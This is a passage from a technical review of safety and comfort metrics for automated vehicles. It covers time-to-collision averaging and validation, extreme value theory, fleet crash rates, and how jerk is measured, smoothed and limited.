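Red-light running changed most on these three turns. The probable explanation is that vehicles that obey the signal have to queue, and each one approaches a stationary vehicle as it joins. Even the gentle stop at the traffic light had a minimum TTC of 1.4 seconds. The pattern is not universal, since both counts fell for northbound right turns. But a developer who judged the westbound right turn by TTC alone would have preferred the version in which two-thirds of the vehicles ran the light.

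### Averages, infinite values and failed runs

Suppose one system has a TTC of 10 seconds in nine encounters and 1 second in a tenth, for an average of 9.1 seconds. Another has a TTC of 6 seconds in all ten, so its average is lower, although only the first system came close to crashing. Averaging inverse TTC gives low values more weight and here correctly ranks the first system as riskier, at 0.19 per second compared with 0.17 for the second.

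In Jia and colleagues' tests with hidden road users, a planner that predicts the paths of hidden vehicles had an average TTC of 13.2 seconds, against 9.1 for a more cautious planner that allows for every position those vehicles could reach. But the first planner spent longer below a TTC of 3 seconds, at 1.4 seconds per scene against 1.1, and scored four times as high on the researchers' own risk measure. A third planner, their own, averaged 35 seconds in scenes that lasted only eight. The averages can be this high because they cover every pair of vehicles at every moment, so a distant car that the ego vehicle is barely gaining on can outweigh a brief close call.

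An average also depends on what the analyst does with infinite values. Suppose system A keeps its distance in eight of ten encounters, which gives an infinite TTC, and has a TTC of 3 seconds in the other two. System B also has two at 3 seconds, but gains on the vehicle ahead in the other eight, with a TTC of 8 seconds:

| Rule for infinite values | Average for A (s) | Average for B (s) |
|---|---|---|
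| Leave them out | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Replace them with 10 s | 8.6 | 7.0 |
| Replace them with 100 s | 80.6 | 7.0 |

Time-to-collision has no finite value when the car is not closing on anything. Leaving those moments out of the average penalises system A for keeping its distance. Assigning them a large number makes the average little more than a count of how often they occur, which favours slow and stationary cars.

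Leaving out failed runs can hide worse problems. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-CASE*, simulated a car following another that brakes hard to a stop, with 18 runs for each controller on each road surface. They averaged the minimum TTC only over runs in which the car stayed in its lane. One controller uses an AI model that interprets camera images to adjust its speed and following distance. Another uses fixed safety limits meant for dry roads:

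| Controller | Road | Successful runs | Minimum TTC (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts to images | Dry | 100% | 3.5 |
| Adjusts to images | Wet | 78% | 4.2 |
| Fixed limits | Dry | 100% | 2.7 |
| Fixed limits | Wet | 94% | 2.7 |

On the wet road, the image-based controller lost control in four of its 18 runs, yet its TTC was higher than on the dry road and higher than that of the more reliable controller it was compared with. Yang and colleagues had good reason to exclude the failed runs from the TTC results, because a car that has left its lane no longer faces the lead vehicle. They also treat the success rate as their main measure, and their own controller completed every run. Even if each failure counted as a TTC of zero, the image-based controller would still have the higher TTC, at 3.3 seconds against 2.6, so failures have to be reported separately.

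Runs that end early cause a related error. In tests on snow without a lead vehicle, two controllers left the lane in 12 of 18 runs, but their average distance from the lane's centre was about 0.05 metres, compared with 0.20 metres for the controller that finished every run. A failed run stops when the car leaves the lane, so it consists mostly of the easy driving before that point, which Yang and colleagues call a "counting effect". The minimum TTC from a run that ended in a crash is misleading in the same way if the analyst discards the crash itself.

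### How much and where a system drove

Minimum TTC can only stay the same or fall as a drive gets longer. If a system has a 1% chance in any hour of dropping below 1 second, it has about a 10% chance of doing so at least once in 10 hours and about a 95% chance in 300 hours. A company that tests more will therefore tend to report a worse minimum for the same software. Counting low-TTC events per mile corrects for this, but only if the miles are driven in similar conditions.

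Crash rates often can't be compared directly because the miles were driven on different kinds of road. Other drivers hit Goodall's volunteers from behind 7.6 times per million miles in business and industrial areas, but only 1.5 times on motorways without traffic signals. A driver who spent 80% of their miles in business areas and the rest on such motorways would expect 6.4 of these crashes per million miles. Reversing the proportions would reduce the figure to 2.7, with no change in how the person drove. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* found this kind of error in one manufacturer's figures, which showed a 43% lower crash rate for its more automated cars than for its less automated ones. Adjusting for the share of freeway driving shrank the difference to 10%.

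### When a higher value does mean safer driving

Within a single encounter, starting to brake at a higher TTC leaves more time to recover from a mistake. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared must start braking by the time TTC falls to 0.8 seconds to avoid a crash. Planned braking at a TTC of 3 seconds leaves 2.2 seconds to spare, and at 2 seconds it leaves 1.2. If the camera takes 1.5 seconds longer than usual to recognise the vehicle ahead, only the car set to brake at 3 seconds avoids the crash.

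The extra margin can benefit other drivers too. In *Comparative Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Strategies at Highway Merges*, Mullakkal-Babu, Wang and colleagues (2020) simulated automated vehicles that respond to a cut-in either when the other car crosses the lane line or as soon as it starts to move over. The early response did significantly better on closeness to a crash, expected severity and overall risk, and human drivers abandoned fewer lane changes. With the late response, risk peaked about halfway through the cut-in.

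On a real road, the software first has to recognise that a cut-in has begun. If it detects cut-ins too readily, it will brake for cars that stay in their own lane, as the fuzzy driver model from UN Regulation 157 did for a car two lanes away, and the traffic behind will have to react. Early braking is an improvement only if the prediction is usually right and the braking is gentle enough for the vehicles behind to respond safely.

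### What a fair comparison holds fixed

In a simulation, both systems should face the same speeds, gaps, road surface and behaviour by other drivers. The car behind has to be present and able to react. If it only replays a recorded track, it will drive into any ego vehicle that slows more than the original driver did, even if slowing was sensible. Its reaction time should also be the same for both systems, because a following driver who reacted in under a second would have stopped in time in the motorway example.

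Both systems should also complete the same route in a similar time, so that neither raises its TTC by driving very slowly. The analyst should decide how to handle infinite values and failed runs before seeing the results, and should report crashes, lane departures and needless stops separately from TTC.

Researchers cannot repeat an encounter on public roads, so they match the driving conditions. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) gives separate human crash rates for freeways and surface streets, broken down by crash severity and type. Even careful matching leaves some differences in conditions. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. The researchers could not correct for this difference because they had no mileage data by speed limit.

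Injury comparisons also need to account for empty cars. Driverless and human-driven vehicles differ in the share of their crashes that involve an injury, and Jang found that this difference was about 42% smaller when the driverless cars had someone inside.

The comparison also has to begin early enough to include each system's approach to the hazard. If every simulated run starts when a child steps out from behind a parked van, the test measures only how well each system brakes. It doesn't count the benefit of a system that would have slowed down before reaching the van, because the test has already set its speed.

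## How well time-to-collision predicts crashes

A fair comparison can show which of two systems keeps the higher time-to-collision (TTC), but not whether the higher value means fewer crashes. Researchers have to check that against real or simulated collisions. In these checks, TTC predicts crashes fairly well when one car is following another, but poorly in almost all other situations.

### Low-TTC events and crash counts

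The most direct way to test TTC is to count low-TTC events and crashes at the same places. The FHWA study of simulated traffic did this for 83 junctions with traffic lights, counting a conflict when TTC fell to 1.5 seconds or less. Junctions with more simulated conflicts had more real crashes, but the conflict counts explained only about 41% of the variation in crashes. Traffic volume predicted crashes better. Busy junctions have more conflicts and more crashes, so a low-TTC count may partly measure how busy a junction is.

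*Innovative non-crash-based safety estimation* made a similar comparison with post-encroachment time (PET), the interval between one road user leaving the crossing point and the next arriving. Short PETs, measured by hand from video, were significantly related to crash counts. This supports counting near misses in general, but it supports TTC less strongly because TTC relies on a prediction of how road users will move.

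*Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) rated 2,000 near-crashes by severity and compared them with crashes and ordinary driving. High- and moderate-severity near-crashes were useful stand-ins for crashes. The study leaves extreme crashes for future work, so there is the least evidence about the most harmful crashes.

Developers want to compare vehicles rather than junctions. Singh and colleagues give both collision rates and low-TTC rates for five vehicles in recordings of driver-assistance tests:

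| Vehicle | Collision rate (× 10⁻⁵) | Share of moments with TTC below 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 0 | 3.8% |
| Car 4 | 0 | 15.3% |
| Car 6 | 0.31 | 5.4% |
| Car 5 | 1.99 | 20.3% |
| Car 7 | 2.87 | 16.5% |

The two vehicles that collided most also had the most low-TTC moments. But Car 6 had collisions and Car 4 had none, although Car 4's TTC was below 3 seconds almost three times as often. An engineer choosing between those two by TTC would have picked Car 6, but five vehicles are too few to draw conclusions from.

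### Estimating crashes from the tail of near misses

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics for estimating how often something happens that is more extreme than anything in the data, such as a flood higher than any on record. Applied to driving, it estimates crash frequency from near misses alone. The analyst keeps either the worst value in each block of time or every value beyond a threshold, fits a curve to these extremes, and extends the curve to the point of contact, where TTC is zero. In the threshold version, the chance that an encounter with a TTC below u ends in a collision is

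$$P=\left(1+\frac{\xi u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale σ describes how far below the threshold the values typically fall. The shape ξ describes how quickly the most extreme values die out. When ξ is zero the formula becomes e^(−u/σ), and when the bracket is zero or negative the predicted chance of a collision is zero. The table applies it to 1,000 encounters with a TTC below 1.5 seconds, with σ set to 0.3 seconds:

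| Shape ξ | Average TTC (s) | Encounters below 0.5 s | Predicted collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.17 | 56 | 17 |
| 0 | 1.20 | 36 | 7 |
| −0.1 | 1.23 | 17 | 1 |
| −0.2 | 1.25 | 4 | 0 |

The averages differ by less than a tenth of a second, but the predicted number of collisions ranges from 0 to 17. The analyst has to estimate the shape from the few most extreme encounters, and sensor errors distort those encounters most.

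*Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* (2014) recommends return levels instead of crash estimates, because its crash estimates had large variances. A return level is the extreme value expected once in a given period, such as the lowest TTC in a month. Return levels are useful for ranking roads but don't estimate the number of crashes.

Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson report a more encouraging result in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*. They estimated collision frequency from a 250,000 km field test and found the results reasonable compared with crash statistics for rear-end collisions. The check can only have been rough, because Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers off the freeways run into the vehicle ahead about once every 3.7 million km, fifteen times the length of the test.

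The result also depends on which measure the analyst extrapolates. In *Comparing Collision Threat Measures for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, the same three researchers found that a measure based on the point where a collision becomes inevitable was more robust than one based on the collision itself. In *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, Åsljung and Fredriksson also found that the choice of measure significantly affected the conclusions.

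One likely reason is that TTC can give the same value to very different encounters. With a TTC of 0.8 seconds, a car can easily brake in time at walking pace but not at motorway speed, so a curve fitted to both kinds of encounter describes neither. The brake threat number reaches 1 when the braking needed equals the most the car can achieve, at any speed. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (2026) uses this number instead of TTC on field data from Volvo cars.

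The method appeals to developers because it warns them earlier. In *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Åsljung used a fictional development project to compare a monitor based on near-collisions with a count of actual collisions. The monitor significantly reduced the risk of exposing the public to an unsafe function.

### One threshold for every road and driver

*Performance evaluation of surrogate measures of safety with naturalistic driving data* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2021) tested six measures on 85 rear-end conflicts from the 100-car study. It classed 28 as high-risk and 57 as lower-risk, then set each measure's threshold to catch all 28 high-risk conflicts.

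TTC needed a threshold of 4.5 seconds, which also flagged 50 of the 57 lower-risk events. The other measures flagged 50 to 55, so TTC was among the best by this standard, although all of them performed poorly. The thresholds had to be so loose partly because of one high-risk event in which two fast cars had almost the same speed, a danger that TTC barely reflects. When Lu and colleagues added errors to the closing speed, TTC's results changed more than those of any other measure, but the change was small.

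Lu and colleagues sorted the 85 events by how the driver braked, and only one was a crash. The study therefore shows how well TTC identifies encounters in which people braked hard, which is not quite the same as how well it predicts crashes.

A threshold that works on one road can also fail on another. Lu and colleagues cite a 2003 comparison by Vogel, in which the share of short headways was fairly constant from place to place but the share of low TTCs was not. Some places may have been more dangerous, but low TTCs also occur wherever cars join a queue, so the same threshold can produce more events at a junction than on an open road even when crashes are equally common at both.

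There is less evidence on different driving cultures, because much of the validation data comes from American volunteers. Even within the United States, the coefficient linking hard braking to crashes was more than ten times as high in Virginia as in California. Developers have little reason to expect a TTC threshold from Michigan to correspond to the same crash risk in Mumbai.

### When a collision becomes unavoidable

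Most tests of TTC rely on someone's judgement of which moments were dangerous. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) replaces that judgement with a calculation. For each tenth of a second of a recorded drive, a program searches for any combination of braking, accelerating and steering that would keep the ego vehicle clear of all others for the next two seconds. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths, so the program doesn't have to predict their movements. If no manoeuvre within the limits of tyre grip avoids a collision, the collision is unavoidable, and a useful metric should already have indicated danger.

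Suppose the ego vehicle is closing on a stationary car at 20 metres per second, and its tyres allow an acceleration of 8 metres per second squared in any direction. Braking can prevent the collision if it begins at a TTC of at least 1.25 seconds. If the next lane is empty, the driver can instead swerve 2 metres sideways, which takes 0.7 seconds. An alarm at a TTC of 1 second therefore leaves enough time to swerve, but it comes a quarter of a second too late if a lorry alongside means the driver can only brake.

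Yan and colleagues simulated 5,050 drives of 400 metres each on a three-lane motorway, 50 of which ended in a crash. They compared TTC with two measures that look for an escape:

- The PEGASUS Criticality Metric (PCM) assumes that other vehicles keep their speed and heading, and calculates how hard the ego vehicle must manoeuvre to avoid them.
- The Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric (MPrISM) assumes that another vehicle does its worst to cause a collision while the ego vehicle does its best to avoid one.

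The researchers varied each measure's threshold and plotted the share of dangers caught against the share of safe moments flagged. TTC had the smallest area under this curve, meaning the worst trade-off, and MPrISM had the largest. PCM caught more dangers than TTC with a similar proportion of false alarms. MPrISM caught the most, but a larger share of its alarms were false. During one uneventful overtake, it predicted a collision within 0.6 seconds because it assumed the other car would swerve across.

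TTC missed a car cutting in because that car was not yet in the ego vehicle's lane. All three measures missed a crash in which two cars moved into the same lane from opposite sides. Yan and colleagues also applied the test to a real crash at a roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where a driver failed to give way. MPrISM gave a warning 0.7 seconds before the collision became unavoidable, and PCM gave one 0.5 seconds before. TTC gave no warning in time because the other car was never a lead vehicle.

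The comparison puts TTC at a disadvantage. Yan and colleagues used the one-dimensional version, but about half of their simulated crashes were angle crashes or sideswipes. They also counted any alarm on a drive without a crash as false, even if the drive included a near miss. NHTSA funded the work and also proposed MPrISM, though the calculation leaves little room to favour MPrISM.

The false-alarm results probably make all three measures look better than they would on real roads, because the simulated cars crashed once every 40 km, far more often than real cars do. There, the measures would flag the same share of safe moments, but crashes are so rare that nearly every alarm would be false. Yan and colleagues suggest MPrISM as a guard inside the vehicle, where missing a danger is worse than a false alarm, and PCM for scoring road tests, where false alarms would distort the result.

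### Learning what spacing is normal

All of these measures start from an assumption about how vehicles will move. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*, instead trained a neural network on ordinary driving, without any crashes, to predict how much space road users normally keep in a given situation. Their generalised surrogate safety measure (GSSM) scores an encounter by how unusually close it is:

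$$M=\log_{10}\left[\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln P(S>s\mid X)}\right]$$

Here s is the actual spacing, X is the context, such as relative speed and direction, and P is the probability that road users in that context would be further apart. If only one comparable encounter in 1,000 is closer, the value in the brackets is 693, which means there is an even chance that none of 693 comparable encounters would be closer. The score is then about 2.8.

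The test data came from the SHRP 2 study, which recorded American volunteers in everyday driving. They comprised 110 crashes, 2,481 near-crashes and 3,777 safe periods of a few seconds each. One of the competitors was a two-dimensional TTC published in 2023. Another was anticipated collision time, the shortest distance between two road users divided by the rate at which it is shrinking. The overall score in the table is the area under a curve of precision (the share of alarms that were correct) against the share of dangers caught, with 1 as a perfect result:

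| Measure | Overall score | Precision when catching 90% of dangers | Median warning time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSSM | 0.900 | 81% | 2.6 |
| Anticipated collision time | 0.824 | 80% | 2.8 |
| Two-dimensional TTC | 0.818 | 67% | 2.8 |

GSSM has the best overall score but warns slightly later. Anticipated collision time is almost as precise at the 90% level, and its formula needs no training. Much of TTC's problem is therefore its test for whether two road users are on a collision course, which a developer can fix without a neural network.

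The type of encounter makes a large difference. The next table compares TTC with a version of GSSM that also uses road and weather conditions and the previous 2.5 seconds of movement. It gives the precision of each measure when it catches at least 80% of the dangers:

| Type of encounter | Events | Two-dimensional TTC | GSSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 1,787 | 93% | 95% |
| Adjacent lane | 611 | 63% | 70% |
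| Crossing or turning | 93 | not reached | 76% |
| Merging | 29 | not reached | 83% |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or animal | 31 | not reached | 80% |

For rear-end encounters, TTC is nearly as good, and its overall score is slightly higher (0.869 against 0.858). For crossing, merging and pedestrian encounters, TTC did not catch 80% of the dangers at any threshold. This is probably because TTC is infinite whenever the predicted paths don't meet, so raising the threshold doesn't flag those cases.

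The events used to test GSSM may favour it. The recordings do not identify which road user caused the danger, so Jiao and colleagues decided this by a vote among the measures and dropped events without a clear winner. The vote included at least eight versions of GSSM and four older measures. GSSM's score also leaves out how severe a collision would be. Because it treats unusual closeness as danger, it could learn that tailgating is normal on a road where everyone tailgates.

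Even the best result here is far from good enough for a warning system. At the 90% level, GSSM raised a false alarm in roughly 14% of the safe periods, and TTC in roughly 30%.

The GSSM in the first of these two tables was trained on German motorway traffic but did well on American crashes and near-crashes, so some patterns of close driving seem to apply in both countries. Jiao and colleagues still want data from more driving cultures before anyone relies on the measure.

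### Human thresholds for machine drivers

Many TTC thresholds allow for the time a person needs to react. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, with braking at 6 metres per second squared, a driver who takes 1.2 seconds to react must notice the danger before TTC falls below 2.0 seconds to avoid a crash. Software that reacts in 0.2 seconds can avoid the crash if it detects the danger before TTC falls below 1.0 second. At a TTC of 1.5 seconds, a driver who hasn't yet noticed the danger will therefore crash, while the software still has almost half a second to detect it and stop in time.

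*To Err Is Human* (Weast, Elli and Alvarez, 2021) argues on these grounds that automated vehicles need their own metrics. The paper proposes metrics that use the system's actual reaction time and the vehicle's braking capability, and describes the result as a "binary calculation of safety" instead of an approximate risk. It is right about reaction times, but the result is not definite, because the calculation also needs values that nobody knows exactly, such as the grip of the road and how hard the car ahead will brake. In the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) formula, plausible changes to such values more than tripled the safe distance.

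The argument for keeping the longer thresholds is that software doesn't always react in 0.2 seconds. That figure assumes the software has already recognised the obstacle. If recognition takes an extra 2 seconds in one encounter out of a thousand, the software needs a TTC of 3.0 seconds in that encounter, more than the human driver did. A threshold based on the software's usual reaction time doesn't allow for the failures most likely to cause a crash. The people around the vehicle, including the driver behind and the pedestrian judging whether the car will stop, also still have human reaction times.

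When software is driving, a low TTC can therefore mean either that it detected the obstacle early and braked late but precisely, or that it detected the obstacle late. A developer can tell the two apart by checking the vehicle's logs, which record when the software first recognised the obstacle. The system's own reaction times, including the slowest, are a sensible basis for judging whether it could have stopped, but human thresholds are still better for judging how quickly other people must react to it.

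A developer also cannot assume that the ratio of near misses to crashes is the same for software as for people. Many human crashes and near-crashes involve a distracted driver. Software is not distracted by phones but may fail to recognise a trailer, so its ratio could be very different.

### What fleet crash records now show

Waymo's record is now long enough to judge its safety directly from crashes. Its cars had about 180 injury crashes in 271.3 million driverless miles through the end of June 2026, or 0.67 per million miles. At the human rate of 3.77 per million miles, there would have been about 1,020. Chance could plausibly move Waymo's count by about 27 either way, far less than the difference of about 840. The human benchmark is less certain, but it would have to be more than five times too high for Waymo to have no advantage.

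A gap this large doesn't take long to detect. Over 1.3 million miles, a fleet as safe as Waymo's would have about a four in five chance of recording at most one injury crash, while a fleet that crashed at the human rate would have less than a one in twenty chance. Waymo drives that far in two or three days, but confirming a 20% improvement between versions takes about 185 million miles.

Before release, a system has no public driverless miles, and an earlier version's record applies to it only if the changes since then don't affect safety. Waymo's total combines many software versions, so a bad one could easily go unnoticed. Suppose a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes and the whole fleet drove 4 million miles on it in a week. The expected number of injury crashes would rise from about three to about five, which nobody could distinguish from an ordinary bad week.

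If the fleet had 10 near-crashes for every injury crash, the same release would raise the weekly number of near-crashes from about 27 to about 54, and engineers would notice within days. This method works only if the new release has the same ratio as the old one. Waymo has now had enough injury crashes to test this by checking whether periods and places with more near-crashes also had more injuries.

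## How jerk is calculated and limited

Unlike time-to-collision (TTC), jerk depends only on the ego vehicle's motion, so calculating it doesn't require predicting what other road users will do. It is still hard to measure, because jerk calculated from speed readings can be mostly noise. Published limits also vary widely, and few come from asking passengers.

### Forwards, sideways and combined

Longitudinal jerk is the rate of change of acceleration along the length of the car, and lateral jerk is the rate of change across it. Total jerk combines the two:

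$$j_{\text{lon}}=\frac{da_{\text{lon}}}{dt}\qquad j_{\text{lat}}=\frac{da_{\text{lat}}}{dt}\qquad j_{\text{total}}=\sqrt{j_{\text{lon}}^2+j_{\text{lat}}^2}$$

Lateral acceleration is v²/R, where v is the speed and R is the radius of the bend. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second enters a bend with a radius of 50 metres, and the driver turns the wheel over one second. Lateral acceleration rises from 0 to 2 metres per second squared, so lateral jerk averages 2 metres per second cubed. If the driver also starts to brake with a longitudinal jerk of −3, the magnitude of the total jerk is about 3.6. At twice the speed, the same turn of the wheel would produce four times the lateral jerk.

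Halfway round the bend, at constant speed, both components of jerk are zero. But an analyst who calculates jerk from the car's map coordinates will get v³/R², or 0.4 metres per second cubed, because the acceleration points towards the centre of the bend and that direction keeps changing on the map. The passengers turn with the car, so they feel only a constant sideways push. The analyst therefore has to convert the acceleration to the car's own axes before calculating jerk.

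Researchers often keep longitudinal and lateral jerk separate. For example, *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Naidja, Font and colleagues, 2025) bases its comfort score on both. A single total for the two directions doesn't show whether the braking or the steering needs work.

### Peak, root mean square and share of time

Analysts summarize the jerk in a drive as one number, using the peak, the share of time above a limit, or the root mean square (RMS), which is the square root of the average squared jerk. The table gives all three for the gentle and abrupt stops at the traffic light described earlier, each measured over six seconds. The abrupt stop ends in a lurch lasting a tenth of a second.

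| Stop | Peak (m/s³) | RMS (m/s³) | Share of time above 2.5 m/s³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 3 | 1.7 | 33% |
| Abrupt | 30 | 4.1 | 18% |

The abrupt stop is worse by peak and RMS but better by share of time, because its lurch is shorter. Software can therefore score better on share of time by making the same change in acceleration more abruptly. Peak jerk doesn't have this problem, but it is the most sensitive of the three to measurement errors because it depends on a single instant.

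RMS jerk uses the whole drive and gives large values extra weight, but it also depends on how much of the drive was uneventful. Adding 54 seconds of steady driving after the gentle stop lowers the RMS jerk from 1.7 to 0.5. *Conditional Affordance Learning for Driving in Urban Environments* (2018) compared three learned controllers on the same driving task, without other traffic. Longitudinal RMS jerk was 0.33 metres per second cubed for the paper's own controller and 1.37 for one trained by reinforcement learning. The comparison is fair, but the values would probably be higher in traffic, where a car has to stop for others.

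### Why jerk is hard to measure

Most cars record speed, and jerk is the rate of change of the rate of change of speed. An analyst has to differentiate twice, which takes three consecutive readings, a time Δt apart:

$$j\approx\frac{v_{i+1}-2v_i+v_{i-1}}{\Delta t^2}\qquad \sigma_j=\frac{\sqrt{6}\,\sigma_v}{\Delta t^2}$$

The second formula gives the typical error in jerk, σ_j, when each speed reading has an independent error of typical size σ_v. At 10 readings a second, a speed error of 0.01 metres per second produces a jerk error of about 2.4 metres per second cubed, nearly as large as the peak jerk in the gentle stop. At 20 readings a second, the jerk error rises to 9.8. More frequent readings increase the jerk error because the real change in speed between readings shrinks while the error in each reading stays the same.

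Video and roadside sensors record positions, which must be differentiated three times to get jerk. At 10 readings a second, an error of one centimetre in each position becomes a jerk error of about 45 metres per second cubed. Accelerometer readings need only one differentiation, so at the same rate an error of 0.05 metres per second squared becomes about 0.7 metres per second cubed. However, accelerometers also pick up vibration from the road and the engine.

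In March 2026 the US standards institute NIST published *Experimental Setup for the Comfort Evaluation in Automated Vehicle* (Guo, Kedia and colleagues, 2026), a plan for braking-comfort tests that record acceleration, jerk and braking duration in an instrumented car over a range of speeds and stopping distances. Averaging repeated runs of the same stop partly cancels random errors.

### How smoothing changes the answer

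The usual remedy is to average jerk over a longer window. The average jerk is the change in acceleration from the start of the window to the end, divided by the window's length. In the next table, the columns for the two stops are calculated from perfect acceleration readings. The last column gives the typical error when acceleration is calculated from speed readings like those above, taken 10 times a second.

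| Window (s) | Peak in the gentle stop (m/s³) | Peak in the abrupt stop (m/s³) | Typical error (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 30 | 2.4 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 10 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

A one-second window removes more than 90% of the noise, but it also removes the lurch, so the two stops look identical in the data. With a 0.3-second window, the abrupt stop still looks clearly worse and the noise is tolerable. A jerk value therefore means little unless the analyst also gives the window, and a limit set with one window doesn't apply to data smoothed with another.

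Smoothing affects how much jerk researchers find in ordinary driving. In *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, De Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023) discuss a 2017 study of everyday driving by Feng and colleagues, who smoothed the acceleration over one second and then found that 99% of jerk values were below 2.6 metres per second cubed. De Winkel and colleagues suspect that the smoothing removed jerks that people would have found uncomfortable, so they included values of up to 15 metres per second cubed in their own passenger experiment.

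### The limit for adaptive cruise control

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets a jerk limit for adaptive cruise control in its standard 15622. The first edition (ISO, 2002) let deceleration increase at no more than 2.5 metres per second cubed, averaged over one second, and limited deceleration to 3 metres per second squared. The second edition (ISO, 2010) raised the deceleration limit to 3.5 metres per second squared but kept the jerk limit.

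Both editions cover free-flowing traffic on motorways and similar roads. In the third edition, ISO (2018) extended the standard to congested traffic by merging in ISO 22179, whose limits depend on speed. *Stress Testing Method for Scenario Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) gives the jerk limit as 2.5 above 20 metres per second and 5 below 5 metres per second. De Winkel and colleagues list the two speeds the other way round, apparently by mistake. The gentle stop at the traffic light, which began at 15 metres per second with a jerk of 3, would have broken the 2010 limit. It would meet the newer limit if that limit falls linearly between the two speeds, which would make it 3.3 at 15 metres per second. ISO is preparing a fourth edition, and the German listing of the draft, DIN's *ISO/DIS 15622* (2026), gives August 4, 2026 as the end of the public comment period.

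None of these limits appear to be based on passenger data. The 2002 and 2010 editions base their lateral acceleration values on how drivers take bends, but give no source for the jerk limit. De Winkel and colleagues note that ISO 22179 gives no empirical basis for its values either.

The limit suits adaptive cruise control, which ISO describes as a convenience that reduces the driver's workload. ISO doesn't require the system to react to stationary objects. The driver can brake harder at any time, so the committee did not have to leave room for an emergency stop. The limit covers only the build-up of braking. For the release, which causes the lurch in the abrupt stop, the 2010 edition forbids a "sudden brake force release" when the system switches itself off at low speed, but sets no numerical limit.

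### Limits from buses and trains

Public transport has stricter limits because some passengers stand. De Winkel and colleagues trace several of these limits. In 1976 Hoberock surveyed research on comfort in public transport and concluded that passengers were unlikely to accept a longitudinal jerk above 2.94 m/s³. In a 1984 study on Swedish trains, Andersson and Nilstam found that walking passengers tolerated the least acceleration and jerk and seated passengers the most, with standing passengers in between.

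Förstberg's study of Swedish trains, published in 2000, most directly links jerk values to the discomfort passengers reported. One in five reported discomfort at a lateral jerk of 0.42 metres per second cubed, and half did at 0.6. But these values came from heavily filtered data. With a different filter, the jerk threshold for the same passengers and trains was 1.18, two to three times as high. The study also measured sideways movement in a train, so its results are weak evidence for how hard a car may brake.

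Bae, Moon and Seo (2019), in *Toward a Comfortable Driving Experience for a Self-Driving Shuttle Bus*, used limits of 0.6 metres per second cubed for jerk and 0.9 metres per second squared for acceleration, in both directions. On a bus with standing passengers, such limits are partly for safety, since someone who loses their balance can be hurt even without a collision.

### Driver profiles in recent planners

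*Self-Driving like a Human driver instead of a Robocar* (Bae and colleagues, 2020) turned limits like these into three profiles for self-driving cars, with jerk limits of 0.6 metres per second cubed for public transport, 0.9 for a normal driver and 1.5 for an aggressive one. *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues, 2026) built the profiles into a learned driving policy. According to that paper, the public transport profile is based on data about when people standing without support lose their balance, the normal profile on thresholds for seated occupants, and the aggressive profile on the extremes of observed human driving.

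The aggressive jerk limit describes how people drive rather than how much jerk passengers accept. These could easily differ, because a driver has a wheel to hold and knows when the car is about to brake.

Other researchers use round numbers from earlier work. *Energy Consumption Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles via Positive Control Input Minimization* (2025) cites the ISO limit but adopts a stricter one of 1 metre per second cubed in either direction. *Influence of Pedestrian Collision Warning Systems on Driver Behavior* (2021), a driving-simulator study, classes jerk as comfortable up to 1, acceptable up to 2 and "unsafe" above that. The "unsafe" label makes little sense in a study of pedestrian warnings, because a driver who brakes sharply to avoid hitting someone will exceed 2 but is driving more safely than one who doesn't brake sharply.

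### What a jerk limit costs in stopping distance

A jerk limit delays full braking. Building up to a deceleration a at a jerk j takes a time T = a/j. During that time the car travels vT − aT²/6 and loses aT/2 of its speed. Adding the distance it then needs to stop from the remaining speed gives

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}+\frac{vT}{2}-\frac{aT^2}{24}$$

The first term is the stopping distance if the car reached full braking instantly, and the other two together give the distance that the jerk limit adds. The next table covers a car stopping from 20 metres per second (72 km/h) that can brake at up to 6 metres per second squared. The last row uses the rate at which the threshold driver in UN Regulation 157 builds up braking, 0.774 g in 0.6 seconds.

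| Jerk limit (m/s³) | Source of the limit | Extra distance (m) | Total distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 33.3 |
| 0.6 | Public transport profile | 75.5 | 108.9 |
| 0.9 | Normal driver profile | 55.6 | 88.9 |
| 1.5 | Aggressive driver profile | 36.0 | 69.3 |
| 2.5 | ISO, at higher speeds | 22.6 | 55.9 |
| 12.65 | Threshold driver | 4.7 | 38.0 |

At a jerk of 0.6 metres per second cubed, the car stops before it reaches full braking, so the formula doesn't apply. The stopping distance is instead two-thirds of the initial speed multiplied by the stopping time of 8.2 seconds.

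Suppose an automated car is 38 metres from a stationary car, at a TTC of 1.9 seconds. If its braking builds up at 12.65 metres per second cubed, it just stops in time. If its jerk is limited to 2.5 metres per second cubed, it hits the stationary car at 14.5 metres per second (52 km/h), while its braking is still building up. With that limit, it would have had to start braking at a TTC of 2.8 seconds to avoid the crash.

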